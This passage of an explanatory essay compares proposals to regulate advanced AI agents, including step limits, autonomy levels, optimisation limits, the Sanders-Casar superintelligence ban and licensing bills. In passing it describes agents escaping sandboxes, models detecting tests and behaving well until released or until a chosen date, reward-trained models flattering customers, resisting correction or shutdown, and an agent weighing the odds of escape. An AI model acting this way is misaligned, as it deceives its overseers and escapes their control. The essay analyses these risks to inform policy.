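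An agent's opportunities depend on the actions available to it as well as its skill. Agents that were good at hacking escaped a sandbox on connected computers. A program that can output only a storm's position has far fewer ways to affect anyone, however well it plans. A ban could reasonably exempt systems whose outputs are simple enough for ordinary software to check.

The claim about testing is the most important because it separates this proposal from ordinary safety regulation. Giving an agent a real chance to escape human control is dangerous, but a test without that chance may reveal little, since a capable agent could recognise the test, as some current models can, and behave well until it is released. Tests do still catch models misbehaving, as the British government's did, so testing weaker models may give some warning before the tests stop working. Researchers can also examine a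 model's internal activity, which does not depend on the model behaving naturally, although it is far from certain that they would recognise a concealed plan.

Enforcement would be difficult. A developer can use ordinary software to turn a published language model into an agent, so controls on computer chips alone would not be enough. Regulators would also have to control access to the most capable trained models, including those already available for download.

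The argument justifies caution about systems that combine broad access, great skill and long plans, but it does not establish what level of capability is too high. Cohen and colleagues would treat a system as dangerous if its developer used enough resources that it might have dangerous capabilities. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, points out that training compute is the only specific measure they suggest. By that measure, a ban could well include today's leading agents, whose developers use enormous amounts of compute and train them to complete long tasks. It would not include a chess program, which plans many moves ahead but cannot act beyond the board.

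### Limiting the number of steps an agent takes alone

Osogami argues that training compute, which the EU AI Act also uses, is a poor measure for agents because much of their reasoning ability comes from computation during use. Measuring that computation instead would be hard. Several people may run copies of an agent on the same problem, one run can reuse results stored from another, and an agent that keeps learning has no clear boundary between training and use.

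He would instead regulate how long an agent operates by itself. In its simplest form, his rule permits T consecutive actions if experience has shown that sequences of up to T − 1 actions have very low risk. A sequence of thousands or millions of actions without such evidence would be illegal. This has the advantage that a regulator could count the actions in the agent's log between one human decision and the next, without having to judge the state of the world in which the agent acts.

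Actions are hard to count because a single command can run a script that sends 10,000 emails. Osogami assumes that each action is harmless in normal conditions, since developers can identify and exclude harmful ones. That is plausible for an agent with a few predefined tools, but not for one that can run any command, because it might delete a company's database in one step. His rule would therefore also need to limit which actions an agent can take.

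Collecting enough evidence would also be hard. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a million ends in catastrophe requires about three million runs without a catastrophe. Extending the limit from 50 actions to 5,000, one action at a time, would then take nearly 15 billion runs. Osogami would also accept sequences that are sufficiently similar to safe ones, which could greatly reduce this number, but someone would have to decide what counts as similar. He notes that an agent might behave harmlessly until a chosen date, so a good record over shorter runs would be weak evidence that a longer run is safe.

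This rule would affect coding agents that work for hundreds of steps without approval. A thermostat that adjusts the heating every minute takes more than 500,000 actions a year, but it should pass because thermostats have a long safe record. The rule is strictest on new kinds of system, which seems right. However, a company could technically comply by having an employee click "approve" every 50 steps without properly reviewing them.

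### Forbidding full autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face propose a different boundary in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank systems by how much control people give up. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tool to use and, higher still, whether to take another step. At the top, it writes and runs new code without human constraints. They argue that risks to people increase with each level, and they favour agents that leave people some control.

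An inspector could check this property more easily than long-term planning, by finding out whether the system can run code it has written and what restricts that code. OpenClaw with its default access would probably be at or near the top level. A coding agent in a sandbox is harder to place, because it writes and runs its own code but only within limits. If any limit made an agent "semi-autonomous", developers could avoid the ban with a weak sandbox. To prevent this, the classification would have to depend on how well the sandbox contains that particular agent, which again raises the problem of measuring capability.

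### Limiting optimisation

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, base their proposal on the errors that occur in all training. They compare a trained model with the best possible model for the same objective:

extra loss = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error

Loss measures how badly a model does on the objective in real use. Approximation error arises because a finite network cannot represent every function. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample, so a network that learned to recognise insects mainly from photographs with leaves in the background may fail on an insect on a plain wall. Optimisation error arises because the training algorithm does not find the exact settings that best fit the data. This last term can be negative, since stopping training early sometimes improves performance on new data, although the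 paper treats all three terms as zero or more. The paper's argument still holds because the total cannot be negative and in practice is almost always above zero.

The objective is itself an imperfect version of what the developer wants. Maier and colleagues connect both problems to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become a poor guide once someone optimises hard for it. Suppose a company trains a customer-service model to raise satisfaction ratings. If the ratings rise by x points, the real benefit to customers is

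benefit = x − x²/20

At first, higher ratings mean better service. The benefit peaks at 5 when x is 10, then falls to 0 when x is 20 and −15 when x is 30. This may be because the model has learned to flatter customers and promise refunds they never receive. The ratings rise throughout, so a developer who looks only at them cannot tell when to stop optimising. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate this turning point in advance, and that general-purpose systems optimised past it would tend to resist correction. They conclude that there must be a limit on how strongly developers optimise such systems.

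In the customer-service example, the company could check each month whether customers' problems had been solved and return to an earlier version if the benefit had fallen. The case for setting a limit in advance therefore depends on the harm being irreversible, as the paper says loss of control would be. It also depends on the turning point leading to severe failure rather than slightly worse service. Maier and colleagues consider severe failure a plausible default but do not prove it.

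The limit would be difficult to write into law. It could not apply to every system with training errors, because even a spam filter has them. Training compute is easy to measure, but the same amount can be used to train a model to predict text or to train it with rewards on long tasks, and the second probably makes a model more likely to exploit a faulty objective. A regulator could limit reward training on long tasks specifically, but would still have to choose a number without knowing at what level the training becomes dangerous.

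The paper's central point also complicates Cohen and colleagues' case. If training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, developers should not assume that a model trained for reward will pursue reward. This makes the model's behaviour harder to predict, but it does not make the model safer.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would ban AI systems based on their capabilities. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary issued before the full text, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

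The proposal would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Other advanced AI development would pause until a new federal department had set safety rules. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment.

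The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" characteristics, traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, breaking into computers, deceiving humans and modifying the system's own functions.

*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that today's models already have these traits. The sponsors' press release said that current models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the traits, so it would outlaw leading models now in use. The article also objects that the criminal penalties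 apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

The criticism is largely right. Read literally, the traits could cover even more systems than Reason suggests. A poker program that bluffs can deceive humans, and an adaptive model changes its own functions whenever it learns. The main definition could also be too broad, because it does not specify whether a system must match an average person or an expert. Current models outperform most people at many written tasks, so some might count as superintelligent under the lower standard.

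The trait concerning AI research is the most relevant to the sponsors' fear, but it is hard to measure. Reason cites an estimate by the research group METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. A court would have to decide whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, and whether to attribute it to one model or to a laboratory using several.

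The sponsors intend the bill, in part, to stop some current development. Sanders told reporters that if industry leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. He compared the possible harm to the Chernobyl disaster or a global pandemic, and his announcement cited the Hugging Face attack. Casar objected to relying on companies' voluntary commitments, which depend on each company's tolerance for risk, and said no other industry works this way. He also said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

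These are good arguments for outside control of the most advanced models, but they do not justify basing a law on such loosely defined traits. A narrower law could cover only models with a combination of traits, such as the ability to conduct AI research without people and unrestricted access to the computers needed for it. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He called it a priority for the next Congress and thought some Republicans might support it.

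Some supporters of strong regulation also think the bill goes too far. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a new AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. The bill directs the United States to seek international agreements, but the domestic ban would take effect without them.

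### Permission and inspection

Three other proposals would judge each model on evidence instead of banning a list of traits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares them. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Main requirement | Who tests the models |
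|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Compliance with government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |

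None of the three proposals is law. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft and the only one with a Republican backer. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Hashim and colleagues observe that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The White House has separately given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

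An important difference is that the SAFE AI Act would have evaluators examine a model before the company uses it internally, as well as before release. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a company's own exercise, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it. Evaluators inside the company could also see how staff had configured the sandbox, which an outsider testing the finished product might never learn. But they would need enough independence to report bad news about their colleagues.

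The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a model's capabilities grow, or the resources used to develop it, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The power resembles Casar's narrower idea, except that regulators could adjust the limit as evidence accumulated. Most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

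Licensing is more flexible than a ban because two models with the same skill may have very different safeguards. It also avoids banning harmless programs, such as one that plays poker. But approval depends on tests, which Cohen and colleagues argue would fail for the most capable planners. A licensing law could partly address this problem by requiring developers to show that a model is safe, and by denying a license when no available test could settle the question. Regulators would then need the confidence to reject a valuable product that had caused no harm.

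### Resilience, and harm that cannot be undone

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that slowing AI progress should be society's main protection. They argue that many of the industry's leaders and some of its strongest critics wrongly believe that superintelligence would remove every other obstacle. In their view, how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than the models' capabilities will. For example, AI may find promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. They would look for ways to make drug testing faster and more efficient, rather than assume that the obstacle will vanish or treat the current rules as permanent.

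This continues the argument of *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, which were transformative without being a separate species with its own plans.

Kapoor and colleagues take self-improving AI seriously. They tested whether agents could do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. This result is compatible with METR's estimate, because AI can speed up well-specified tasks without being able to choose good research questions. But it suggests that a legal test for "automating" research should include open-ended work, or the test will mainly measure how well models do on tasks with easily checked answers.

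They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when someone has a dangerous one. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences. Hospitals could keep procedures for working without computers, software companies could repair flaws faster, and laboratories that make DNA to order could screen orders for dangerous sequences. These measures don't require a definition of superintelligence, and they also protect against human attackers and ordinary accidents.

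The main reply is that resilience comes too late if the first serious failure is permanent. A hospital can restore its records from a backup, but people who have lost control of an AI system may be unable to regain it. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warned of an "irreversible loss of human control" in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). Maier and colleagues cite irreversibility as a reason to set a limit before anyone knows where the danger begins.

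This reply is strong against plans for recovery but weaker against measures that make a catastrophe less likely to begin. For the example agent that plans 1,000 days ahead, escape is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 63%. Better-secured computers and payment systems could keep the chance below that level. But the defences would have to improve as fast as the agents, and an agent that planned 10,000 days ahead would need only a 10% chance. Kapoor and colleagues themselves argue that institutions change slowly, so it is doubtful that these defences will be ready in time.

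Delay does permanent harm too, since some patients die before a treatment arrives. A temporary restriction on the most dangerous development is easier to defend than a permanent ban, particularly if governments use the time to strengthen defences and improve tests. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, though they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. A pause that ends when specified tests and defences exist would meet that objection better than one that ends when a new department decides it is ready.
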